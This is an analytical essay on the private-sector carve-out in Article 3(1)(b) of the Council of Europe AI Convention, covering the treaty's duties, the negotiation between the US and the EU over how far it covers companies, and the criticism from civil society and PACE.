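# The private-sector carve-out in the Council of Europe AI Convention and the criticism of it

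## What the treaty requires for public bodies and for companies

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is an international treaty on the use of AI and its effects on people's rights and on democratic government. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, works to protect democracy, the rule of law and human rights. It dates from 1949 and has 46 member states, 27 of which also belong to the EU, as Rotenberg (2025) reports in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Convention applies in full where public authorities use AI. For companies, each state chooses between applying the treaty's main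 chapters and taking "other appropriate measures". Critics call the freedom not to apply those chapters to companies a carve-out, and much of the argument about the treaty concerns how large a gap this leaves in its coverage of companies.

Only states and the EU can join the Convention. A state that signs is a signatory, and it becomes a party, with duties under the treaty, once it has ratified and the treaty is in force. The Convention applies to companies only through what their governments do to implement it. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which directly regulates public and private providers of AI systems.

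Nor does the Convention give individuals new rights. The negotiators chose the form of a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion over how to put them into practice. The Council of Europe (2024) published an official commentary with the treaty, the Explanatory Report, and in it the drafters disclaim any intention to create new human rights. (The commentary is an aid to reading the text and, on its own terms, not an authoritative interpretation of it.)

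### Chapters II to VI

Chapters II to VI contain the substance of the treaty, and most of the duties there require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some end. The word "maintain" means that a state whose discrimination law or data protection law already achieves that end need not pass anything new. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, parties may also use administrative measures, guidance, case law and industry agreements, provided that the response is in proportion to the severity and probability of the harm.

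Under the general obligations in Chapter II, states must keep AI activities consistent with existing human rights law and protect democratic institutions, courts and public debate. Chapter III adds principles on human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Chapter VI covers how states implement the treaty. They must do so without discrimination, and should pay attention to children and people with disabilities. The chapter also encourages public consultation and digital literacy, and preserves any stronger protection that exists elsewhere.

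For a person adversely affected by an automated decision, the most important provisions are in Chapters IV and V. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, to the extent that a state's international obligations already require remedies. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that relevant information is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the affected person. The information must be enough for that person to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". The person must also have a real possibility of complaining to a competent authority.

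Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees where an AI system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights. The drafters give human review of the decision, before or after it takes effect, as an example. The article's rule on notice is weaker, requiring states to "seek to ensure", as the context warrants, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a person.

Article 16, the only article in Chapter V, requires each state to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks throughout an AI system's life. These must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. The state must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

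These duties have thresholds that each party interprets for itself. It decides whether a system's effect on human rights is "significant" and what "substantially informed" means, though both judgements must be consistent with human rights law. So even a party that applies Chapters II to VI in full has considerable discretion.

### Article 3(1), step by step

Article 3(1) covers activities at any stage of an AI system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it divides them according to who carries them out. (A separate paragraph lets parties leave out activities that protect their national security.)

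Subparagraph (a) obliges each party to apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. Paragraph 27 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report defines "public authority" broadly, as any entity of public law, from a supranational body down to a municipality, and any private person while exercising "prerogatives of official authority". Under paragraph 28, the treaty continues to apply when a public authority delegates its responsibilities to a private actor or directs one to act. The paragraph mentions activities under a contract with a public authority, other private provision of public services, and procurement.

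The rule keeps a ministry from escaping the treaty by outsourcing, and its reasoning comes from general international law. Stoyanova compares subparagraph (a) with the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which attribute to a state the acts of its organs, of bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The European Court of Human Rights has similarly held, in cases such as *Costello-Roberts v. United Kingdom* (1993), that a state keeps its human rights obligations when it hands services to a private body.

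Subparagraph (b) covers the remaining private actors, which means most companies most of the time. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from their AI activities "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of this Convention". Under Article 1, that object and purpose is to ensure that AI activities are "fully consistent" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to paragraph 29 of the commentary, a state therefore cannot merely acknowledge the risks, but must adopt or maintain measures to address them. The same paragraph adds that no new legislation is required, and that administrative and even voluntary measures may be enough. A state could therefore meet this binding duty with a code of practice that companies are free to ignore, if it can show that the code addresses the risk.

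Each party must declare to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe how it will meet the duty in (b), either by applying Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking other appropriate measures. It makes the declaration when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and can amend it at any time. Under paragraph 31, the Secretary General passes each declaration on to the other parties straight away.

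Paragraph 30 records that the drafters expect the approach of states that decline full application "to develop over time" as their regulation of the private sector evolves. The drafters evidently hope that these states will move towards fuller coverage, but the commentary is non-authoritative and sets no deadline. The right to amend also allows a state to reduce coverage, since nothing in Article 3 prevents it from starting with full application and later switching to other measures.

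The two options differ in content. Stoyanova finds the line between them hard to draw, which seems right if one looks only at the *form* of the measures, since existing law and administrative action can satisfy either. But full application requires information sufficient to contest a decision, a route for complaints, procedural guarantees, and risk management with documentation. A state that chooses other appropriate measures has a goal but no such list of requirements. Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, object that neither the treaty nor the commentary clarifies what the other measures can be or what the obligation concretely consists of. Their objection is sound about the minimum that a state must achieve but slightly unfair about form, because paragraph 29 does name administrative and voluntary measures.

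### What kind of clause this is

Subparagraph (b) imposes a duty on the state for private sector activities whichever option it picks. A government that did nothing about AI in the private sector, and had no existing law that addressed the risks, would be in breach. Some descriptions of the clause therefore do not quite match its wording. Hoxtell writes of "exemptions of most private sector activities", but a full exemption would leave the state with no duty under the treaty for those activities.

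For companies, the treaty lets a state either apply Chapters II to VI or take other measures that fulfil "the obligation set out in this subparagraph". That obligation is to address risks and impacts in line with the treaty's purpose, and it doesn't require a state to reproduce Articles 14 to 16 by other means. The Council of Europe's own announcement of May 2024, reproduced in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), simplifies this by presenting the options as two ways of complying with the treaty's principles and obligations. Rotenberg similarly writes that states may accept the relevant provisions directly or take other measures to comply with them. Both accounts suggest that either option commits a state to Chapters II to VI.

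The declaration is not a reservation either. A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or modifies the effect of a treaty provision for itself. Article 34 permits only the federal reservation in Article 33. A federal state may use it to take on obligations consistent with the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states, provided that the Convention still applies to the central government. It must also commend the treaty's provisions to the constituent states on matters within their powers. By contrast, every party must make a declaration under Article 3(1)(b), and Article 36 lists declarations and reservations as separate items for notification. A state that chooses other appropriate measures is using an option the treaty provides, so the ban on further reservations does not apply to that choice.

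Negotiators also considered two simpler models. Under an opt-in, the treaty would cover companies only if their government chose to include them; under an opt-out, it would cover them unless their government exempted them. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* attributes the opt-in to a group led by the United States and the opt-out to the EU. States normally have to announce what they are leaving out of a treaty, and Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) observed that an opt-in would spare them that embarrassment.

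The final clause does not fully follow either model, because every party must make a declaration and is bound by the duty in (b). For Chapters II to VI alone, however, it is closer to an opt-in, since those chapters apply to a private actor outside subparagraph (a) only if the state has chosen full application. A state that made no declaration would breach its duty to declare, but the text sets no default, so nothing in Article 3 would place its companies under those chapters.

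### The same CV-screening tool in three settings

Suppose a tool scores job applications, marking down gaps in employment, and discards those below a cut-off. It rejects a woman who spent three years at home with a small child. The Council of Europe's commentary on the treaty identifies recruitment as one of the uses of AI that could harm human rights, so this example falls within the treaty's concerns.

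In the first setting, a ministry has hired a contractor to screen applicants for its own vacancies. The contractor is acting on behalf of a public authority, so subparagraph (a) applies regardless of what the state has declared about the private sector. The state must have measures to secure equality and manage the tool's risks, which would include testing where appropriate. If the tool significantly affects human rights, the state must also ensure that the applicant can get enough information to contest the rejection, can complain to a competent authority, and has effective procedural guarantees such as human review. Whether she is entitled to notice is less clear, because Article 15 refers to people "interacting" with a system and she may only have uploaded a file. Her entitlement would be clearer if a chatbot had interviewed her.

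Suppose instead that the employer is a retailer in a state that chose full application. The retailer is not acting for a public authority, but the state has undertaken to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, so the applicant should have the same kinds of protection: equality, information, complaint, procedural guarantees and risk management. The details may differ, because the drafters allow states to take account of the specific features of the private sector and, for risk management, of how much documentation different kinds of company can handle. A small shop might therefore have less paperwork than the ministry's contractor.

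If the retailer is in a state that chose other appropriate measures, the state must still address the risk that hiring tools discriminate, in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It might enforce its existing employment law, or issue guidance and agree a voluntary code with employers. The Convention does not require it to provide the specific protections in Articles 14 to 16. The applicant may have some or all of them under domestic law or another treaty, and Article 3(1)(b) forbids the state to use the clause to cut back its other international human rights obligations. But if domestic law gives her no explanation or human review, she cannot point to a specific article of the Convention that required her government to provide them.

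She cannot bring a claim against the employer under the Convention itself in any of these settings, because its duties fall on the state. She benefits from those duties through national law.

The boundary between the settings is not always clear. A private hospital might treat some patients under a contract with the health service and others who pay for themselves. If it uses an AI system to decide which of the publicly funded patients to see first, paragraph 28 points towards subparagraph (a), since the hospital is providing a public service under a public contract. For the paying patients, subparagraph (b) looks like the better fit. The answer is less clear if the hospital uses the CV-screening tool to recruit nurses who will treat both groups. One can argue that staffing is part of delivering the contract, or that the health service bought care and left hiring to the hospital. Stoyanova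 warns that "acting on behalf" and the idea of public powers behind it are open to dispute, and that "public services" has no settled meaning either. One possible test is whether the state has historically performed the function, but the answer will differ between countries.

The answer matters little in a state that chose to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, because those chapters cover the hospital either way. If the state chose to take other appropriate measures instead, the answer determines whether Articles 14 to 16 cover a rejected nurse at all.

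## How the negotiators arrived at the choice

The earliest drafts of the Convention applied to public and private actors alike. Article 3(1) took its two-part form late in the negotiations, after the United States had refused binding rules for private companies.

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) negotiated the convention. Every member state had a vote, and observer states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part without one. Anyone can compare the successive drafts, but it is harder to establish what each government wanted. The evidence is mostly leaks to the press and seven interviews from July and August 2025. Hoxtell lists the interviewees by role only: a government participant, two members of the CAI's Bureau, a European Commission representative, an AI expert, and one person each from civil society and the private sector.

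### Companies in the first three drafts

The CAI's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, proposed the first text in June 2022. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) obliged parties to apply the treaty throughout an AI system's life, whether the actors were public or private. Article 6 then added requirements for the public sector alone, such as a legal basis for each system and a prior look at whether its use was necessary and proportionate. These extended to private entities acting on the state's behalf. So the contractor category in today's subparagraph (a) goes back to the first draft, but there it only triggered *extra* duties on top of a general rule. (The draft was a restricted document. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* made it public and wrongly described it as limited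 to the public sector.)

Some delegations already had doubts about this breadth. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention* (2022), Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad", and Switzerland wanted the treaty to reflect the different responsibilities of public and private actors. The Council of Europe's own commission against racism, by contrast, regretted that the stricter rules in Article 6 applied only to the public sector, since it said discrimination by companies was no less frequent or damaging. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), an observer for business, told its members in its *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the draft covered companies but that states would very probably choose the legal mechanisms themselves, a prediction that proved fairly accurate.

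The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, kept the reference to public and private actors but gave them partly different rules. Where a public authority's use of AI interfered with human rights, the state had to ensure the interference was lawful and necessary in a democratic society. For essential goods and services, including housing, employment and finance, the state had to ensure that public and private actors complied with human rights law only "insofar as" existing law already bound them. The state also had to give these actors guidance on preventing harm.

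The redress provisions made no such distinction. Article 20 required a right to human review whenever an AI system made or substantially informed a decision affecting human rights. The applicant rejected by the retailer's CV tool could therefore have expected human review in any state that joined, if the decision affected her rights and no lawful restriction applied.

By July the draft no longer mentioned public and private actors. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered AI systems with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This wording still included companies, so the omission did not narrow the treaty. But the omission is weak evidence of agreement, because the chair and the secretariat had written the article and the committee had not yet discussed it.

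The United States had already put forward a different proposal, which Euractiv obtained and published in June 2023. It would have applied the Convention to AI systems used by the state or on its behalf, and let each party extend that scope by making a declaration. A state that made no declaration would have had no duty concerning private companies.

### Options A, B and C

After a second reading, the committee still had three competing versions of the scope clause. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December, lists all three without identifying their sponsors. The plenary that was supposed to settle the matter was five weeks later.

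Option A kept the July approach. The treaty would have applied to all AI activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so each party would have had to apply every chapter to its companies as well as its ministries. The measures could have varied with the severity and probability of harm, but a state could not have exempted the private sector from the chapters on remedies or risk management.

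Under Option B, the Convention would apply to public authorities and entities acting for them, while for other private entities each party would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention". A government could have chosen its own steps for a private company such as a retailer, but those steps would still have been meant to realise the whole Convention.

Option C had the same general scope as Option A, so the treaty would have covered companies from the start, but it set different implementation duties for the public and private sectors. For public authorities, a party would have had to take all appropriate measures, including legislation, to ensure compliance. For private entities, it would have had to "address progressively risks and impacts" in accordance with the Convention's requirements.

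The final text most resembles Option B, which also separates public authorities and their contractors from everyone else. The final text's duty to address risks and impacts comes almost word for word from Option C. The declaration is in none of the three versions of the scope clause and seems to come from the US proposal, although it is now compulsory.

The standard for companies also became looser. Option B referred to the realisation of the Convention and Option C to its requirements, whereas the final treaty only requires parties to act in conformity with its object and purpose. This may matter little in practice, since "appropriate steps" already leaves governments plenty of discretion. But under Option B, a critic could have asked which steps were meant to realise the article on procedural safeguards, whereas under the final clause, a state that chose other measures can answer that the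 article does not apply.

### The American position and its supporters

According to Hoxtell, the US said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for government use of AI, including use by companies working for public agencies. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, so the negotiators had no comprehensive federal law to guide them. The Biden administration could act only within existing law, and its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The administration did have authority over government contractors, so including them caused little trouble.

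This account depends mainly on the unnamed government participant and the Commission representative, who argued the other side, but the reasoning is plausible. An order to federal agencies does not require a retailer to tell job applicants why it rejected them, and Chapters II to VI would have required the US to have measures that impose this kind of requirement. The reasoning is weaker against a general duty to address risks, because a state can meet that duty partly with laws it already has.

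The US wanted to keep its companies out of the treaty, but its officials also hoped that democracies would agree on how governments should and should not use AI. One Bureau member told Hoxtell that the treaty could help in the contest with China.

The US government also received conflicting advice at home. In October 2023, a group of members of Congress urged the State Department to support a treaty covering both sectors, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2023). They pointed out that the administration itself had called companies' voluntary commitments only a first step towards binding obligations. In a letter published by SIIA (2024), three technology trade groups took the opposite position, arguing that binding treaty rules might conflict with those commitments and that Congress should not lose its authority to "an unelected European body".

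The UK, Canada and Japan backed the American position, according to Hoxtell's interviewees. The UK is a member of the Council of Europe and had a vote, although several accounts, including Akin Gump's, list it as an observer. Statewatch noted that the UK's 2022 comments, which officials wrote during a change of government, did not call for the convention to cover the private sector, while several other delegations' comments did. Japan's early objection to the scope is documented. Hoxtell gives no separate reasons for Canada's support.

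Israel's position is the least certain. Euractiv counted it among the supporters of a public-sector treaty in June 2023, as did Akin Gump and CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* in early 2024, but Hoxtell does not include it.

### The Commission's case, and the EU states that wanted signatures

The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's member states, asked at the CAI's September 2022 meeting for more time to align the treaty with the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft. Global Partners Digital (2022), a civil society observer, pointed out that this effectively barred EU members from negotiating individually. The Commission did not receive its mandate until that November. Hoxtell's interviewees say that the Commission had deliberately slowed the talks and that serious negotiation began only in spring 2023.

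The European Commission opposed the US proposal, arguing that AI threatens human rights whether a public body or a company uses it, so a treaty for the public sector alone would miss much of the danger. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* adds that the Commission considered the American approach contrary to international law. Commission officials also thought the treaty should make clear to both sectors that they had responsibilities, even if states kept some freedom over enforcement. An opt-out also suited the EU because the AI Act was going to regulate companies anyway.

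The opt-out was itself a concession. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* (2024) reports that the Commission offered to let states exempt private entities from certain obligations for a limited time. A government that used this option would have had to announce the exemption and eventually let it lapse.

The Commission lacked solid support. Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania reportedly preferred a treaty that many states would sign over a stricter one with few members. The several sources that give this list do not independently confirm it, because Hoxtell takes it from the National Law Review article, Euractiv and one interview with a Bureau member.

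The preference makes sense because the AI Act would bind companies in these countries whatever the treaty said. A weaker clause would therefore do little harm to their own citizens, but could do more to people in countries without such a law.

### From deadlock to adoption

The CAI's Bureau met on 12 January 2024 to prepare an informal drafting session for the following week, according to the Council of Europe's *9th Bureau Meeting* (2024). The full committee then met in Strasbourg from 23 to 26 January but could not agree on the treaty's scope. Akin Gump reports that the United States and its allies threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The Commission had intended its opt-out to address American concerns, but the meeting ended without a decision on it, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*. The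 US and the EU then had to find a solution before the next plenary in March.

States without a vote could hold up a committee of 46 because they could refuse to sign the treaty. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* observed that the treaty would lose power and reach without the US, Canada and Japan, and the EU governments that cared most about wide membership had good reason to take the threat seriously. Another possible motive, suggested by a single anonymous source to Euractiv in 2023, was that the Council of Europe hoped Washington would pay for promoting the treaty abroad, as it did for the organisation's cybercrime convention.

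The plenary of 11 to 14 March 2024 produced the compromise that became Article 3(1). Secretary General Marija Pejčinović Burić welcomed the finished text in a press release on 15 March. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the text on 17 May.

### National security, with the sides reversed

On national security, the United States wanted broad coverage, while the EU insisted on an exemption. The first two drafts had excluded only national defence. In 2022 Japan asked how national defence differed from national security, and doubted that anyone could separate military from civilian purposes while a system was still being designed.

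American officials reasoned that any government might one day apply to join. If the treaty covered national security, a state such as China could not join without accepting limits on its security services' use of AI. The officials also argued that governments that respect human rights should not set an example by exempting themselves. Hoxtell's sources for this account are the government participant and the civil society representative.

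The Commission could not agree to include national security because the Council of the EU had given it no mandate to do so. Member states regard security as their own responsibility under the EU treaties, and they had just secured a national security exemption in the AI Act. The US eventually gave way, and a similar exemption went into Article 3.

The exemption comes with a statement that the activities it covers are to comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Hoxtell counts this statement as a success for civil society. It looks like a smaller success next to the December draft, in which several proposals granted the exemption only "if" the activities complied with international law. That wording reads as a condition, whereas the final text only records an understanding that the activities comply.

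Both disputes arose because neither Washington nor Brussels would accept a treaty that went beyond what it could deliver at home. Each obtained leeway on the activities it could not commit to covering, but Hoxtell does not report that they traded one exemption for the other.

### Who was in the room

Civil society groups argued for equal coverage of companies throughout the negotiations, but had to do so from outside the drafting group. In September 2022 the US, supported by Canada and the UK, proposed that only potential parties belong to that group. Accounts conflict on whether the committee approved the proposal. According to ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it never formally did, although the minutes presented the proposal as approved. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the official report of the January session, treats the decision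 as already taken.

Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, asked the committee to reconsider, or at least to let them watch the drafting. Four member state delegations sympathised. ICC reports that the UK and the EU then proposed to uphold the decision to exclude them and that the other countries agreed. The exclusion had the committee's clear approval from January onwards, whatever had happened in September. Two of Hoxtell's interviewees say that the Commission had at first favoured an open process but gave in to some EU member states.

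The chair replied to the complaint that plenary meetings would precede and follow each drafting session, so observers could comment and propose wording. But according to Hoxtell, observers had little time to do this, and confidentiality rules kept them from consulting their own members. Governments defended the closed group as faster and more candid, especially since their positions had been leaking.

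Open negotiations might not have changed the outcome for companies, since the Commission made much the same argument for covering them inside the drafting group and failed to persuade the others. But secrecy made it easier for a government to resist coverage of its companies without defending that position in public.

Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the participants, but Hoxtell's interviewees say that business representatives held back because they saw early on that the treaty would contain broad principles for governments to interpret. American firms did not expect the treaty to lead to new rules for them, and European firms would be subject to the AI Act either way. Business attendance at the plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft.

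That account fits the meetings better than the lobbying. In their letter of 24 January 2024, the second day of the deadlocked plenary, SIIA and the two other trade groups strongly opposed any binding standards for private industry. So part of the American industry did see a threat, but the letter cannot have created the US position, which was at least seven months old by then.

### Who prevailed

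Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach won, and the National Law Review article agrees on scope. They are right about Chapters II to VI, because the exemption the Commission offered would have expired, while the final clause has no time limit.

The result looks less one-sided, however, when compared with the American proposal of June 2023, which contained neither a compulsory declaration nor the duty to address risks from private companies. In CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI* (2024), Global Partners Digital described the outcome as a treaty that covers both the public and private sectors and leaves states a choice. This description is closer to the treaty's wording than "opt-in" is, but it overstates how firmly the treaty covers companies.

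How much of this the EU achieved is uncertain. Hoxtell credits the Commission with the compulsory declaration and with preventing the complete exclusion of private-sector uses. The Commission may well deserve credit for keeping the remaining duty in the text, but the final bargaining weakened that duty, which had been stronger in December's Options B and C.

Hoxtell also says that companies working for public bodies were covered because the EU resisted, but this is doubtful. The zero draft had already applied its public sector rules to these companies, the US proposal included systems used on the state's behalf, and Hoxtell writes elsewhere that the point was mostly uncontroversial for the US.

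A government that chooses not to apply the convention fully to companies has to tell the other parties. This weakens the suggestion that the compromise spared the US the embarrassment of openly exempting its companies, although a government can describe its choice as taking "other appropriate measures", which sounds much better than an exemption.

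## The argument that the choice removes protection against companies

The best-known criticism of the carve-out comes from open letters that campaigners published before negotiators agreed on the clause, Article 3(1)(b), in March 2024. Some of what the campaigners feared did not happen. Later critics could work from the actual wording, and their complaint is narrower.

### Objections to the drafts

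On 5 March 2024, six days before the final plenary opened, more than 90 organisations and a group of academics called on the negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally. DARE network's *Open letter to Council of Europe’s AI Convention negotiators* names four initiators: the Conference of INGOs of the Council of Europe, CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and European Digital Rights (EDRi) also signed. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) said that the treaty risked giving companies "a free pass", and that letting states leave companies out of scope would be "a blank check".

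That phrase was too strong for the December 2023 draft, which the letter linked to. Option B would still have obliged states to take "appropriate steps" for private companies, and Option C would have obliged them to address the risks they pose progressively. The phrase fits the American proposal of June 2023 better. It may also fit some of the late drafting, because Ævarsdóttir's report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024), mentions new opt-out clauses in the version that delegations received before the last plenary. AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI*, a press release from the same month, was more careful. It warned of a treaty that could not apply to companies, or that at least left states free to choose, and the negotiators did agree to give states a choice.

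Canadian organisations and experts wrote to their government after reports that its delegation wanted to remove the safeguards for private-sector AI. According to CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs*, they argued that removing them would violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and might endanger data transfers from the EU. The Charter argument looks weak, because the Charter binds governments, not companies, and a government does not breach it merely by declining a treaty obligation. Their point about consistency was better, since Canada was then debating a bill on consumer privacy and AI.

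A letter to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, quoted by Ævarsdóttir, suggested that if the United States thought some provisions clashed with American law, it should take an exception for itself and not ask other countries to "sacrifice safeguards they are prepared to establish". The clause as adopted largely meets this objection, since any state may apply Chapters II to VI to its companies and Article 22 allows it to grant wider protection.

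The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, took part in the talks within the EU delegation. In a statement of 11 March, the EDPS (2024) said that the Committee of Ministers had asked for a treaty "of a transversal character", or one that cuts across sectors, and objected that a treaty only for public authorities and their contractors would contradict that mandate. The final text is wider, so the objection no longer applies in its original form. But the EDPS also expected that the whole draft was so general that it would be applied inconsistently and create legal uncertainty, and the choice in subparagraph (b) adds another source of inconsistency.

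### Objections to the adopted clause

On 14 March, as the plenary ended, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) responded to the compromise in a statement that Ævarsdóttir reproduces. The network objected that a different approach for the private sector, "including non-binding regulation", creates an important protection gap.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, had to give an opinion before the Committee of Ministers could adopt the treaty. PACE approved its opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), unanimously on 18 April 2024. The opinion warmly welcomes the treaty as a whole but calls its treatment of companies "a significant loophole". PACE reasoned that the declarations make states' obligations hard to predict, and that human rights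 law already requires states to protect people from abuse by private actors.

The Assembly proposed amendments to several other articles but none to subparagraph (b). Instead, it urged all member states to choose full application. Ævarsdóttir had preferred Option A and would have accepted a conditional opt-out that kept companies covered by default. She called the final system "à la carte" but thought reopening the talks was unrealistic.

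ECNL's later statements offer limited evidence about the clause. Its *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) compares the treaty to an "(empty) eggshell". *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), a guest article ECNL wrote in July for the website of EDRi, of which it is a member, lists the exemption for national security, the lack of a principle on health and the environment, and imprecise language about states' duties. It does not mention the private-sector clause, Article 3(1)(b).

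Others addressed companies. 5Rights Foundation's *AI Treaty recognises child rights, fails on corporate oversight* criticises the lack of a strong framework for the private sector. Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024) is more favourable and only asks signatories to apply the treaty to companies. Opinion also varied among people who had wanted equal coverage. Rotenberg signed the March letter, but in 2025 he described the adopted treaty as covering the private sector. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* presents the regulation of companies as one of the treaty's two unique features.

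Critics argue that companies create most of the risk to people's rights, that a state choosing other appropriate measures has no definite minimum to meet, and that nobody can compel it to do more. As a result, they say, people who suffer the same harm get different protection in different countries.

### How much of the risk comes from companies

The critics offer little evidence for the first premise. The March signatories wrote that private companies largely provide AI systems and often use them. PACE and ENNHRI said that private entities develop and deploy "many" systems, a weaker claim than "most". None of them gives figures for systems, complaints or injuries.

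The gap in the treaty mainly concerns systems that companies use for their own purposes or develop for general sale. A police force's use of facial recognition software bought from a private firm falls under subparagraph (a), so the share of systems that companies build does not measure the gap. Applying the treaty fully to companies would only partly help with development, because Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with rights. Babická and Giacomin object that this exclusion prevents any early check and could let developers create technologies that conflict with human rights from the start. The objection is fair, but the exclusion covers public and private developers alike.

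The drafters' own Explanatory Report provides better evidence. Paragraph 18, which Stoyanova quotes, lists areas where one side has much more power than the other. Some are mainly private, such as credit decisions, recruitment, targeted advertising and the selection of online content. Others are mainly public, such as welfare benefits, policing, criminal justice and border control. The list supports the claim that companies create serious risks in several areas, but not that they create most of the risk, especially as only states can imprison or deport people. The critics don't really need the stronger claim, because a treaty with weak rules on credit and hiring would have a large gap even if governments were the greater danger.

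### What counts as an appropriate measure

Babická and Giacomin make the fullest argument for the second premise in a November 2024 analysis for *Opinio Juris*, a blog on international law. Both worked at the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of lawyers that promotes human rights. They argue that the undefined alternative makes the law less certain and predictable, which jeopardises the treaty's aim of keeping all AI activities consistent with human rights. They consider the danger greater because companies are so important in developing and using AI. They conclude that states should use their declarations to guarantee the same level of protection in both sectors.

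The Explanatory Report permits voluntary measures, which makes the critics' worry more concrete. Ævarsdóttir notes that PACE had already concluded in 2020 that ethical principles companies adopt for themselves are inadequate tools for regulating AI, because they do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight. A state could reply that it supervises its voluntary code, but the treaty does not specify how closely it must do so.

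The reply is that the duty to address risks is binding and that measures must conform with the treaty's object and purpose. The best legal basis for this reply comes from Stoyanova, who compares subparagraph (b) with the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds only states but can require them to regulate private conduct. On her reading, the clause imposes *positive obligations*, which are duties to act and not merely to refrain from harm. They include taking measures before any harm occurs.

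Article 1(2) strengthens the reply because it requires measures to be in proportion to the severity and probability of harm. It is in Chapter I, so it applies whichever option a state has declared. A voluntary code might therefore be enough for a system that recommends films, but not for one that decides who gets a mortgage.

Still, a breach of such a standard would be hard to prove. In her discussion of Article 4, Stoyanova explains that whether a state has violated duties of this kind depends on whether the authorities knew or should have known of the risk, whether action could have reduced it, and whether it was reasonable to expect that action. Harm alone does not establish a violation. The same reasoning probably applies to subparagraph (b). If a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects an applicant despite a voluntary code, a critic of the applicant's government would have to show that relying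 on the code was unreasonable. Under full application, the critic could instead point to a missing complaints procedure.

Stoyanova's analysis also limits how much protection critics can claim full application would provide. In July 2023 the drafters replaced most of the specific individual rights in the early drafts, such as the right to human review, with general duties on states. Article 15 also requires a *significant* effect, while human rights law generally requires remedies for minor interferences too. A state that declines to apply Chapters II to VI to companies therefore withholds less protection than it would have under the early drafts.

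She does not think general wording always means weak protection. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, but a system on the list can avoid that label if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task", a phrase whose meaning is open to dispute. So a more detailed text can also leave gaps, although it gives critics something more specific to argue about.

### Who could make a state do more

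Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done under subparagraphs (a) and (b). A state that chose other appropriate measures must therefore describe them to the other parties. Ævarsdóttir says negotiators added this duty as part of the compromise on scope, and she regards it as compensation for the unequal treatment of companies. But the treaty does not fix the interval between later reports or prescribe their contents.

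The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, where governments that have joined the treaty meet. Under Article 23, the Conference can identify problems, including the effects of declarations, and make specific recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty. It can also hold public hearings. The Explanatory Report says that parties should take the recommendations into account in good faith, but that the recommendations are not legally binding.

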